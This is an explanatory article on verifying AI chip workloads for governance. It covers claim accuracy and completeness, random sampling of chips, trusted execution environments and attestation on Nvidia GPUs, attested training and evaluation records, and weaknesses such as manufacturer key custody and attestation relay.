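# Hardware verification of AI accelerators: trusted execution environments, memory monitoring and tamper-evident enclosures

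## What is being verified, and where an AI chip can be observed

Hardware verification of AI accelerators is a group of methods for checking what another party's AI chips have computed. An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, such as an Nvidia graphics processor (GPU) or a Google TPU, together with its attached memory. The prover runs the chips and makes a claim about them, and the verifier checks that claim. The methods are for cases where the verifier will not accept the claim on trust and the prover will not hand over its models, data or code. Some methods rely on security features inside the chip, and others on a separate monitor beside it or an enclosure that shows tampering. A competing approach records the traffic on the network cables and requires no changes to the chip. A few of the security features are already on sale, but most of the rest exists as proposals and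 prototypes.

### One claim, three parts

Suppose a company declares, "These 10,000 chips only run inference on approved models." Inference means running a finished model to get outputs from it, while training means creating or changing a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, breaks claims of this kind into parts that can fail separately. The declaration must be accurate, meaning that the reported models and inputs really produced the outputs. The workload must obey the rule, which here means that the models are on the approved list. The declaration must also be complete, meaning that the chips did nothing else. Completeness, which the word "only" implies, is difficult to show because it requires evidence that something did not happen.

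A dishonest company could violate accuracy by reporting one model and running another, compliance by truthfully reporting an unapproved model and hoping that nobody checks the list, or completeness by reporting accurately on 9,000 chips and omitting the training run on the other 1,000. Baker and colleagues also divide completeness by place, since undeclared work may happen on chips the verifier knows about or on chips it doesn't. If accuracy, compliance and both kinds of completeness hold, no large-scale use broke the rule. A prover who wants to cheat needs to get past only one check and will choose the weakest, so the whole scheme's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest check, though Baker and colleagues concede that small violations spread over several checks could add up to a large one. A very good method for checking accuracy is therefore worth little on its own.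 *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for instance, addresses accuracy and the completeness of work inside a known cluster, and leaves others to determine whether the declared work is allowed.

Hardware verification can begin only after someone has found and counted the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI has located facilities holding 15% of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips and has traced 15.7 million of the total to an owning company. Epoch looked only for large sites that appear in public sources, so a government with inspectors and informants should do better. Still, satellite surveillance is reliable only above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-class chips, and the fleet in the example is right at that threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as violations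 come to require less computing power, the search for hidden capacity will become unworkable before any other part of an agreement.

Verification also takes the rule as given. Whether following the rule keeps anyone safe is a separate question. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, lists properties of a training run that a verifier could establish: the total computation, whether the training text contains code for cyberattacks, the share of training steps that used reinforcement learning, and the finished model's scores on agreed tests. A verifier might confirm beyond doubt that a model took fewer than some number of operations to train and still not know whether the model is dangerous.

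### Evidence about the past, control over the future

Verification produces evidence about what chips have done, while enforcement prevents a forbidden use or penalises the owner for it. In nuclear arms control, different bodies do these two jobs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects, and it refers apparent breaches to states for enforcement, mainly through the UN Security Council. Such a system can still work when a party refuses to admit inspectors, because the parties can agree beforehand to treat refusal as a breach.

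The line between verification and enforcement is less clear for chips, because a device that records a workload may also be able to block it. Under offline licensing, for example, a chip slows down or stops once it has used up its allowance of computation. This is enforcement, although the chip's meter would work equally well for verification. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides its proposals into those that give outsiders visibility and those that let them impose a rule.

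The choice affects how strong the hardware has to be. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a report series on hardware guarantees, hold that an enclosure used for verification need only be tamper-evident, because anyone who opens a large number of devices leaves marks that an inspector will find. Guarantees about future use need a tamper-responsive device, which disables the accelerator before an intruder can get around the rule. Evidence of tampering would not deter an owner who has already decided to break the agreement openly.

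### Who might cheat

The literature distinguishes covert adversaries, who break a rule only if they expect to keep looking compliant, from overt adversaries, who break it openly. Most verification proposals, including Shavit's, are designed for covert adversaries, but how capable the adversary is depends on who is checking whom.

In domestic regulation, a government checks companies on its own territory. Petrie and Aarne treat these companies as covert adversaries that must limit how many people know of the fraud, because any of them might report it. The group need not be tiny, since dozens of Volkswagen employees took part in the technical changes that let its cars pass emissions tests. Where inspectors turn up at random, a company would have to make its tampering very hard to see, or confine it to the few devices it could plausibly report as lost.

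Export control poses a different problem, because the seller has no reliable way to learn who holds a chip once it has left the country. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips through a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) separates the questions an exporter would want answered: where the chips are, who has them, and what they are computing. The smuggler in the CNAS case was a covert adversary for as long as inspectors might visit. Whoever holds the chips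 afterwards has much less reason to appear compliant, which is presumably why export-control proposals so often include licences that expire.

Under a treaty the prover is a state. Petrie and Aarne suppose that a state could put hundreds of specialists on a secret effort, and that it might help to design or manufacture the verification hardware and leave subtle flaws in it. If the state then abandons the treaty openly, they imagine thousands of experts at work, and a single software flaw might unlock every chip in the country. Even so, they require only that most actors lose more by cheating than they gain, not that security be perfect. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) ranks adversaries as commercial, non-state and state, and likewise prefers tamper-evident assurance on the IAEA's model to absolute tamper-proofing. That seems a sensible aim against a state that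 cheats covertly, but it does nothing about one that cheats openly. A treaty that depends on chips staying locked after a breakdown would need much stronger protection.

### Where the idea came from

The proposals are recent, and most build on Shavit's paper of March 2023. In that design, firmware on each chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights in its memory, the owner would keep a record of each training run that could account for those copies, and governments would track chips from the factory so that nobody could build up an uncounted stock. Ansari reports that in 2024 Aarne, Fist and Withers, writing for the American policy institute CNAS, estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, with another 4 years before enough of the chips were in use. Ansari also reports that RAND, another American policy institute, identified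 counters already present in Nvidia's H100 that a licence might cap. In August 2024 Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, in *Interim Report*, proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). A separate open-source processor would sit between each accelerator and the outside world, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, and could stop violations as well as record them. They wanted prevention because some violations might do harm that no later penalty could undo.

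### Inside the rack

The core of an accelerator is the processor die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside it in the same package. It consists of stacks of memory chips that hold the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its working data. A host CPU, an ordinary processor, prepares the data and sends the accelerator its instructions. A small management controller oversees the board and reports measurements such as power use.

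Large models need many accelerators at once, so more hardware is needed to connect them. Petrie and Aarne describe Nvidia's NVL72 rack, which holds 72 GPUs in trays of four, alongside host CPUs and network cards. The GPUs within a rack exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's very fast scale-up network. The network cards connect the rack to other racks over the slower scale-out network. Separate cables run to the internet and to storage, and a management network connects the controllers.

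These connections differ widely in speed. Petrie and Aarne put the H100 at about 3 terabytes per second (TB/s) between processor and memory, 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s) over NVLink, and 128 GB/s over PCIe, the standard connector to the rest of the server and the wider network. For the current Vera Rubin generation, StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* lists about 22 TB/s to memory and 3.6 TB/s over NVLink for each GPU. Nvidia lists the network cards at 1.6 terabits per second (200 GB/s) for each GPU.

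| Point of observation | H100 | Vera Rubin | What an observer could read there |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | about 3 TB/s | about 22 TB/s | Model weights and working data |
| Scale-up links (NVLink) | 900 GB/s | 3.6 TB/s | Intermediate results passing between accelerators |
| Link to the host CPU | 128 GB/s (PCIe) | 1.8 TB/s (NVLink-C2C) | Instructions and input data |
| Network card | reached over PCIe | 200 GB/s | Traffic between racks |
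| Management controller | not on the data path | not on the data path | Power use and the state of the board |

A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. At the speeds above, the processor can read all of that memory in about 13 milliseconds, but sending its contents out through the network card would take nearly 1.5 seconds. A monitor closer to the die can observe more, but it has to handle data faster.

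The die offers the most detail. Ansari, drawing on RAND's study, notes that the H100 already counts arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic on its links. But engineers designed these counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so a determined owner might falsify the readings. An observer with access to the memory could see which model is loaded. An observer at the host CPU could see the programs sent to the accelerator, but these show what the chip did only if it executes them faithfully.

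Monitoring points farther from the chip capture less of the computation but cover more machines. Petrie and Aarne point out that a single accelerator may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, while the pattern of exchange between accelerators shows what the group is computing. The network card is well placed to record this exchange between racks, and some data-centre operators already install cards of their own choosing, but it would miss traffic that stays on NVLink inside a rack. The management controller would be easy to replace with a trusted version, but because the workload does not pass through it, an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

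An AI chip can also be observed through its power supply, without access to its data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current flowing into an Nvidia H200. Electrical readings are hard to fake without physical changes, but they give only a vague indication of what the chip is doing. Ansari reports that classifiers combining power, network and utilisation data have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against an owner who disguises the work.

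Several of these points would give useful evidence about the company that claims to run only inference. Training keeps changing the weights in memory, while inference does not. Large training runs also need far more communication between chips than inference does. To hide a training run, the company would have to falsify the readings from every source the verifier consults and keep them consistent with one another.

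### Checking a sample

No verifier could store all the data that 10,000 AI chips move. At full speed, one H100 moves about 260 petabytes a day to and from its memory, and even its slower PCIe link could carry 11 petabytes a day. One alternative is to check a small part of the data at random.

Suppose a share p of the chips took part in a forbidden run and the verifier inspects n chips chosen at random. Each inspection misses the guilty chips with probability 1 - p, and all n miss them with probability (1 - p)^n. The verifier therefore finds at least one with probability

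1 - (1 - p)^n.

If 100 of the 10,000 chips are misused, p is 0.01, and 300 inspections give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The formula does not depend on the size of the fleet, so 300 inspections would give the same chance with a million chips if 1% were misused.

Sampling favours the verifier when the violation is large. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 accelerators, according to Petrie and Aarne. A secret run of that size would occupy a fifth of the example fleet, and 14 inspections would find it with better than 95% probability. Finding a ten-chip run with the same probability would take about 3,000 inspections. Baker and colleagues therefore limit their framework to activities that use thousands of chips for months, and warn that sampling may fail to separate small violations from statistical noise.

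The formula also assumes that the prover can neither predict which chips will be checked nor withhold any, and that inspectors always recognise a non-compliant chip. If they recognise one only half the time, the effective share falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the same 300 checks have a 78% chance of finding at least one. The quality of the evidence on each chip therefore matters as much as the number of checks.

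### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Random checks are of little use if the prover can rewrite its records after learning which ones the verifier wants. Cryptographic hash functions can address this problem. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. The same data always produce the same string, and changing a single bit produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct different data that produce the same string. The string also doesn't reveal the data, provided the data are not easy to guess.

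The owner of a private key can use it to sign a message digitally, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key produced the signature and that the message has not changed since. A prover can commit to data without revealing it by giving the verifier a signed hash of the data at a known time. If the verifier later asks for the data, only the original will match the hash.

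*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* applies the same principle to a whole data centre. The verifier captures, hashes and timestamps all traffic in and out, and the prover must later show that its declared workloads match those hashes. It can do this without publishing anything. Baker and colleagues suggest opening such records inside a computing cluster whose security both sides have checked, and releasing little more than a verdict.

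A commitment makes later changes to a record detectable, but a company can still hash a false log. A verifier therefore needs to know which component wrote the log and whether the owner could interfere with it. Signatures have a similar limit, since they prove only that someone used a particular key. In attestation, a chip signs a statement of the software loaded on it. An owner who copies the private key out of the chip can sign any report in the chip's name, so attestation depends on how well that key is protected.

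## How trusted execution environments attest to AI workloads

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a chip whose code and data the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter. The chip holds a secret key, installed by the manufacturer and kept from the machine's owner, and uses it to sign reports on the software it has loaded. Much of the demand for TEEs came from cloud computing, where a customer rents a server from a provider whose staff control the operating system and could otherwise read whatever is in memory. In AI verification, the operator is the prover, and the party who wants evidence is an outsider who may have no software on the machine.

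### What a TEE adds to older protections

Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a cable, but a processor has to decrypt data before it can compute with them. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes how a TEE addresses this with a memory encryption engine, which encrypts data on their way out to memory and decrypts them only when the computation needs them. The industry calls this confidential computing. Fully homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting them, but researchers broadly agree that TEEs are more practical for AI models, according to Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), an essay from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

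Secure boot is an older protection that is easy to confuse with attestation. When a machine with secure boot powers on, each stage of software checks the signature on the next stage and refuses to run it if the check fails. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the company's white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), explains that Nvidia's GPUs use secure boot to run only firmware that Nvidia has signed. But secure boot gives an outsider no evidence of what loaded. A chip might also start an old signed version with a known flaw, unless it has what Petrie and Aarne call rollback protection, which rejects any version below a stored number. Attestation gives the verifier a list of what loaded, with version numbers, and the verifier decides whether that is good enough.

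A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small security component, usually on the motherboard, that records hashes of the software that loads at startup and can sign the record for a remote party. It does not protect programs while they run, so an administrator who controls the operating system can still read their memory. A TEE provides a signed record and also isolates the running program.

Intel's SGX, an early TEE, protects a single application, and developers had to write software specially for it. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, so ordinary programs can run inside it with little or no change. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine (CVM). The hypervisor, the software that creates virtual machines and can normally read them, still allocates memory and devices to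 a CVM but can read its data only in encrypted form. Nvidia's GPUs support confidential computing only when paired with a CPU that has TDX or SEV-SNP.

### How the chip builds its evidence

Hardware commonly isolates memory by either blocking access to it or encrypting it. ARM's TrustZone, for example, divides memory into two worlds and blocks ordinary software from the secure one. Encryption leaves the memory layout unchanged and protects all data leaving the processor, using keys in registers that no software can read. Someone monitoring the memory bus then sees only ciphertext, although Gloria Z notes that the pattern of memory accesses remains visible.

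Isolation would be of little use to a verifier who did not know what was running inside. The chip therefore takes measurements. As each piece of software s loads, the hardware hashes it and folds the result into a special register r:

r(new) = H( r(old) followed by H(s) ).

Software can add to this register but cannot set it to a chosen value. Its final value depends on every piece of software that loaded and in what order. If the operator loads a modified driver at the third stage, every later value changes, and nobody knows a practical way to restore the expected value by loading more software.

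The chip then has to show that the measurement came from real hardware. At the factory, the manufacturer fuses a unique secret key into the silicon. This device key usually certifies a separate attestation key, which signs the reports. The manufacturer signs a certificate for the device, and its own certificate is at the top of the chain. A verifier who already holds the top certificate can check each link downwards and conclude that the signature came from a genuine chip of a known model. Without the chain, as Gloria Z observes, a verifier would know only that some key had signed some hash. Everyone who relies on the chain has to trust the manufacturer's handling of its keys, which is a serious concern between rival states.

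### One attestation on a GPU server

Suppose a server has one protected CPU and eight Nvidia GPUs, and its disk holds the encrypted weights of a proprietary model. The model's owner will release the decryption key only to a machine in an approved state. The exchange that follows combines the sequence in Nvidia's white paper with the usual practice for CVMs.

1. The operator switches the GPUs into confidential mode and resets them. In each GPU the root of trust checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware, measures it, and closes off outside access to the GPU's protected memory.
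2. The hypervisor starts a CVM and assigns the GPUs to it. The CPU measures the CVM's initial contents and encrypts its memory with a key that the hypervisor cannot obtain.
3. The driver inside the CVM opens a session with the firmware in each GPU. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a method by which two parties agree on a secret over a line that others can overhear, and from then on they encrypt what they send to each other.
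4. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
5. The CPU and the GPUs each produce a report with their measurements and the nonce, and sign it.
6. The verifier checks the signatures and certificate chains, confirms that the nonce is its own, and compares the measurements with reference values for approved software and firmware.
7. If everything matches, a key server releases the decryption key into the CVM. The weights become readable only there, and the model starts.

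The nonce prevents the operator from reusing an old report from when the machine was still in order. Nvidia runs a remote service that carries out the comparison in step 6, but a verifier that distrusts this service can run the comparison itself with Nvidia's local verifier. The last step protects a party that has a secret to keep, and Nvidia recommends it to companies that want to place a model in somebody else's data centre. A government inspector usually has no secret to protect, so the inspector gains only the signed report.

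A GPU cannot read the encrypted memory of a CVM directly, so the driver copies encrypted data into an unprotected area, called a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it inside its own protected memory. The CPU and GPU both number their messages and use the number in the encryption. If someone alters a message or resends an old one, the receiver's check fails. Blackwell GPUs can skip the bounce buffer and the extra copying when the CPU supports a newer standard for encrypting the connection itself.

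Confidential mode also removes several sources of information that a verifier might have wanted to use. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the management controller then receives only general information about the card's health, and that the GPU disables its performance counters because they could reveal what a customer's program is doing. These are the same counters that a licence might have capped. Petrie and Aarne add that the mode blocks third-party devices from reading the GPU's memory. A verifier that relies on confidential computing therefore has to get most of its information from software inside the TEE or persuade the manufacturer to open a controlled channel.

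### From one GPU to a rack

Confidential computing can now cover work that spans GPUs, though several papers from 2025 and 2026 still describe it as unavailable for such work, as it was in the earliest releases. Nvidia first offered the feature in 2023, on the Hopper generation, for one GPU per CVM. It later added a mode for eight-GPU Hopper servers that assigns all eight GPUs and the four switches connecting them to a single CVM, with attestation covering both the GPUs and the switches. To preserve performance, Nvidia removed encryption from the NVLink connections among the GPUs, so data travels over them inside the server in readable form.

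Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits for encrypting NVLink traffic, but software support took longer. Nvidia's release notes for its 580 driver listed the B200 at one GPU per CVM. A user then confirmed in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with the 590 driver. Corvex (2026), a cloud company, announced in March 2026 that it had such a system in production, with encrypted links among the GPUs and attestation of both CPU and GPUs. The announcement shows that customers can buy this capability, but it is not an independent security test.

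Nvidia extends the security boundary to a full rack with its Rubin generation, describing the Vera Rubin NVL72 as one security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists eleven cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, including Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave.

| Generation | Largest group in one protected environment | Traffic between GPUs | Support for the claim |
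|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 8 GPUs and 4 switches | Unencrypted | Nvidia's documents |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 8 GPUs | Encrypted | Nvidia's documents; Corvex's production system |
| Rubin (NVL72) | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs | Encrypted | Nvidia's product description |

The rack-scale claim deserves more caution than the eight-GPU one. In the abstract of a June 2026 conference talk, Nertney and Gilson (2026), both of Nvidia, listed unsolved problems: implementations differ across the industry, standards for attestation policy have gaps, and someone has to prove that dozens of separately signed components belong to one machine, so that a report from a chip elsewhere cannot be substituted for one of theirs. They also promised to describe Nvidia's method for joining several machines, which large training runs will need. The 2,048 accelerators that trained DeepSeek's V3 would need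 256 eight-GPU servers, or 29 Rubin racks. A verifier of such a run would receive hundreds or thousands of signed reports and still need evidence that the machines had worked together on one job.

Nvidia's *Supported Platforms*, a page for operators who run confidential containers, requires all GPUs on a host to be in confidential mode and assigned to a single virtual machine. An operator might well find an unsupported way to mix protected and unprotected GPUs, so a verifier should treat the rule as a convenience that makes honest operators' servers easier to describe.

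Many frontier models run on chips from other companies, and there is less evidence about these. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a post by elsiejang1, states that Google's TPUs do not yet support confidential computing, but Gloria Z reported in June 2026 that Google's design for private AI mentions protected TPUs. Perhaps Google has the feature for its own services but has not offered it to cloud customers. Anthropic trains and runs models on TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, and Nvidia's GPUs. A declaration about a mixed fleet like this can be no stronger than the weakest attestation available among its chips.

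### What it costs in speed

The most detailed current measurements come from Nvidia's own July 2026 post, *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. Nvidia engineers ran Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, on a Blackwell B300 server with confidential mode on and then off. They varied the number of simultaneous requests from 4 to 256 and tried two prompt lengths.

| Prompt length | Loss of throughput across seven request levels | Worst case |
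|---|---|---|
| 1,024 tokens | 2.0% to 7.5% | 128 requests at once |
| 8,192 tokens | 1.0% to 3.6% | 256 requests at once |

The median performance loss across all fourteen settings is 3.5%. Only two settings lost 2% or less, so Nvidia's headline figure of "up to 98%" of normal performance is better than the typical result. Most of the loss comes from encrypting each instruction to the GPU, which adds a fixed delay that matters more when each piece of work is small. The encrypted path between CPU and GPU is also slower, which can slow programs that move a lot of data. Attestation itself adds almost no delay because it normally happens once, at startup.

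For the company with 10,000 inference chips, a 3.5% loss means buying about 360 more chips to serve the same customers, and a 7.5% loss means buying about 810 more. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept an extra cost from verification hardware of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% with high-level backing. The extra cost of confidential inference is roughly what they guess developers would accept to satisfy a regulation. However, the test used patched serving software, and an operator without those patches might lose more. The test also measured only inference, so it gives no firm figure for training.

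Purely cryptographic methods are far slower than TEEs. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced particular outputs without revealing the model or requiring trust in the chip, but Gloria Z puts the slowdown at several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold slowdown, for example, would leave 10,000 chips doing the work of 10. This is why so many verification proposals rely on TEEs despite their security weaknesses.

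### From attested software to a compliance record

Nvidia warns its customers that confidential computing does not certify a workload by itself. A report that a machine started a certain program is not enough to show that a company followed a rule. To provide that evidence, the program also has to record what it does and sign the record in a way that ties it to the attested machine.

A program running in a confidential virtual machine (CVM) can use a session key to sign records of its work. After the CVM starts, the program creates a new key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory. It places a hash of the public key in a field that the CPU includes in its signed report. A verifier who checks the report then knows that the private key belongs to this program on this machine. The program can sign any number of records with that key, and the verifier need not repeat the hardware check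 for each one. A typical record contains hashes of the code, the input data and the output, so the prover can share the record without handing over the files.

According to Ansari, the compute thresholds and reporting arrangements of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all depended on developers' self-reported figures. Signed training records would improve on this by letting regulators rely instead on a program whose contents they have approved.

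An attested evaluation uses the same method to show that a particular test ran on a particular model. It is useful because the developer does not want to give its weights to an auditor, and the auditor does not want the developer to see the questions, since the developer could then train the model to pass. Each side first checks the attestation of an agreed testing program. The developer then sends the program the key to the weights, and the auditor sends it the key to the test. The program runs the test, signs the score together with hashes of the model and the questions, and deletes everything else. O'Gara and colleagues expect such hardware to let outsiders run sophisticated evaluations without direct access to the weights.

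The auditor learns how one set of weights performed on one set of questions. If the developer serves a different model to the public, the score does not apply to that model. To detect this, the auditor can also request an attestation from the public servers and check that the hash of their weights matches the hash of the weights that were tested.

There is still little practical experience with attesting AI workloads. Gloria Z describes published experiments in which researchers ran verification protocols with a small model inside a CPU's protected environment, and calls for tests with frontier models and production systems. Mithril Security's AICert, an open-source tool for tracing how a model was trained, was unfinished in August 2025, when RAND advised readers not to use it for production systems. Hardware has since advanced, and eight-GPU environments are in commercial service, so what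 is missing now is mostly tested software and agreed procedures.

### A fine-tuning run, from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to show a regulator how it adapted an open model with 70 billion parameters. It trained the model further on two million customer-service conversations, using one eight-GPU Blackwell server with an Intel CPU. Neither the conversations nor the finished weights may leave the company.

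Before the run, the company and the regulator agree on the source code of the training program. Both compile it and get the same hash, P. The company commits to its files by sending the regulator hashes of the base model, B, and of the data, D. The regulator replies with a nonce.

The CVM starts the agreed program, which creates its session key and collects signed reports from the GPUs. It then reads the base model and the conversations, hashes them itself, and trains. After training, it hashes the final weights to get M and signs a record containing B, D, M, the training settings, the number of tokens processed and the hashes of the GPU reports. The regulator gets a package of perhaps tens of kilobytes about a 140-gigabyte model.

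| What the regulator receives | What it checks | What it may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| CPU report | Intel's certificates, the nonce, and whether the measurement matches P | A genuine Intel CPU started the agreed program in a CVM after the nonce went out |
| Eight GPU reports | Nvidia's certificates, the nonce and the firmware versions | Eight genuine GPUs were in confidential mode with approved firmware |
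| Public session key | Whether its hash appears in the CPU report | The program in that CVM holds the private key |
| Training record | The signature, and whether B and D match the earlier commitments | The program read exactly those files and produced the weights with hash M |

The regulator can also work out the size of the run. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic of training at six operations per parameter per token. If the conversations average 500 tokens and the program reads each once, the run processes a billion tokens and takes about

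6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 operations.

This is about 1/24,000 of the 10^25 operations at which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The regulator does not have to rely on the company's token count, because the attested program counted the tokens.

The regulator still does not know whether the training data contains, for example, malicious code, because the hash D identifies the file without revealing its contents. If the rule forbids such material, the parties need to agree on another program that reads the same file in a TEE, searches it and signs a verdict together with D. An evaluation program could likewise test the finished weights in a TEE and sign the score together with their hash, M. By matching the hashes across these records, the regulator can follow one model from its training data through its tests to the servers on which customers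 use it. The records do not cover other runs on other machines.

Small choices in the program can make the evidence unreliable. Gloria Z gives the example of hashing weights before the software converts them to a lower precision, or hashing them without including how the numbers are arranged. Two models that behave quite differently could then share a hash, even if the hash function has no weakness. Checking that a compiled program matches its source code can also fail, because compilers and build tools often introduce small differences between machines. The usual fallback is to have a trusted outside service build the program and sign the result, which adds another party to trust.

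### Private inference as a commercial product

Companies already use a similar procedure for ordinary users. Gloria Z examines the designs of AI services from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and the start-up Tinfoil, all of which are meant to prevent the company itself from reading what people type. The user's app requests an attestation from the server and checks it before opening an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE. The companies also publish logs or source code so that outside experts can judge whether the attested program respects privacy. An inspector could use the same published material to make much the same check without seeing any conversations.

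The services have also shown that measurements can be incomplete. A program may have the expected hash and yet behave differently because the hash left out a setting or startup option. The security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized this problem in its audit of WhatsApp's design, according to Gloria Z. Tinfoil includes its configuration file in what the hardware measures. A small program that runs first enforces the file, obtains the GPUs' attestations and adds the results to the signed report. A governance scheme would need the same care, for instance to stop an operator from switching off a safety filter through an unmeasured setting.

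Demand appears to be growing. Find AI List's *NVIDIA Confidential Computing to Help Expand Apple’s Private Cloud Compute* reports that Apple's service now uses Nvidia GPUs as it expands from Apple's own data centres to Google Cloud. VentureBeat reports that 75% of organisations in a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, and the research firm IDC were adopting confidential computing. But most of these adopters were running pilots, and only 18% of all surveyed organisations had the technology in production.

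Gloria Z hopes to build AI governance on this market. A company that already serves its models from attested machines could add rules to the measured program, such as a safety filter on every request or a log of the computing each request used, and an auditor could confirm that the rules were in place without reading users' data. That would be much easier than persuading companies to install inspection equipment that earns them nothing. Gloria Z concedes, however, that the commercial incentive is limited. Customers will pay for protection against a curious employee or a careless cloud provider, but they have little reason to pay for protection against a state that owns the data centre and can take the machines apart.

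## What an attestation leaves unproved

Suppose a data centre sends an inspector a validly signed report for each of its servers. The inspector wants to conclude that the data centre complies with an agreement, say one that allows only inference on approved models. Getting from the signatures to that conclusion takes five premises:

1. The key that signed each report exists only inside a genuine chip.
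2. The chip isolates the program as its manufacturer claims, so the operator can neither read it nor change it.
3. The measurement covers everything that affects what the program does.
4. The measured program obeys the rule.
5. The data centre did no other computing.

The argument needs all five premises, so doubts about them add up. An inspector who is 95% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 77% sure that the data centre complies. Only a manufacturer or a skilled attacker could undermine the first premise, but an operator could make the fifth false without breaking any security.

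### Who can vouch for a chip

The certificate chain links a signing key to a chip, but a verifier has to trust the manufacturer that the link is real. Gloria Z calls the origin of the keys the hardest part of TEE hardware to accept. Anyone with the authority to certify a new device key can produce valid reports with any measurements, without owning a chip. A corrupt manufacturer could therefore certify keys for a hundred servers that do not exist and issue reports that they are running approved inference around the clock, while a hundred real servers train a forbidden model.

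*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root key material for every processor they ship, because they need it to set the processors up. The engineer admits this is speculation. If it is right, a government could order a manufacturer to hand over keys in secret. The essay cites US national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to tell anyone. The government issued more than 11,000 in 2023. These letters normally seek customer records, though, and a demand for signing keys would go far beyond that.

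How much the risk of forged certificates matters depends on who is inspecting whom. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so a Chinese inspector of American data centres would have to consider that the US government might obtain false certificates from them. An American inspector of Chinese data centres full of Nvidia chips has less to fear from forgery, although China would then worry about hidden access to its own secrets. Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably could not rely only on manufacturers from one country.

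Splitting the authority to certify devices among several keys would make forgery harder. If a second organisation, from a country that distrusts the first, also had to certify each device, a forger would need both to cooperate. But the second certificate adds little protection unless that organisation has independently confirmed that the device's key is in a real chip. Inspectors could do this during a visit by recording the public key of every chip they find, and accept only those keys afterwards. New certificates for imaginary chips would then be useless. The remaining danger would be that the manufacturer had kept copies of the real chips' private keys.

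A physically unclonable function (PUF) addresses that danger. It is a circuit or structure whose manufacturing irregularities yield a secret key, and disturbing the structure destroys the key. Nobody has to generate or install the key, so no factory has a copy. Gloria Z sees a method like this as the only way to avoid having to trust someone about where the keys came from. Two rival governments could watch together as each chip first produced its public key. This seems to answer the custody objection well, provided the PUF circuit works as its designers claim.

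An attestation signed by a genuine key in a genuine chip does not prove which machine the inspector is dealing with. Research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that a client could verify a legitimate protected server and still send its data to a compromised one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The researchers tested seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The weakness affects Meta's private AI system for WhatsApp, among others. An inspector could therefore check a compliant server while a different one runs the actual workload.

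Intel has published a partial remedy called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. According to the Ritual engineer, the scheme is optional and its tools have not yet shipped. It suits cloud customers, who have already decided to trust Google or Microsoft. In verification the operator is the one under suspicion, so the statement would be much stronger evidence if an inspector signed it.

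### Attacks on the isolation

Manufacturers designed TEEs mainly to resist hostile software. Cloud companies deter physical attacks with cameras and locked cages, but under a treaty the prover owns these safeguards, so they can't be relied on to deter the prover itself.

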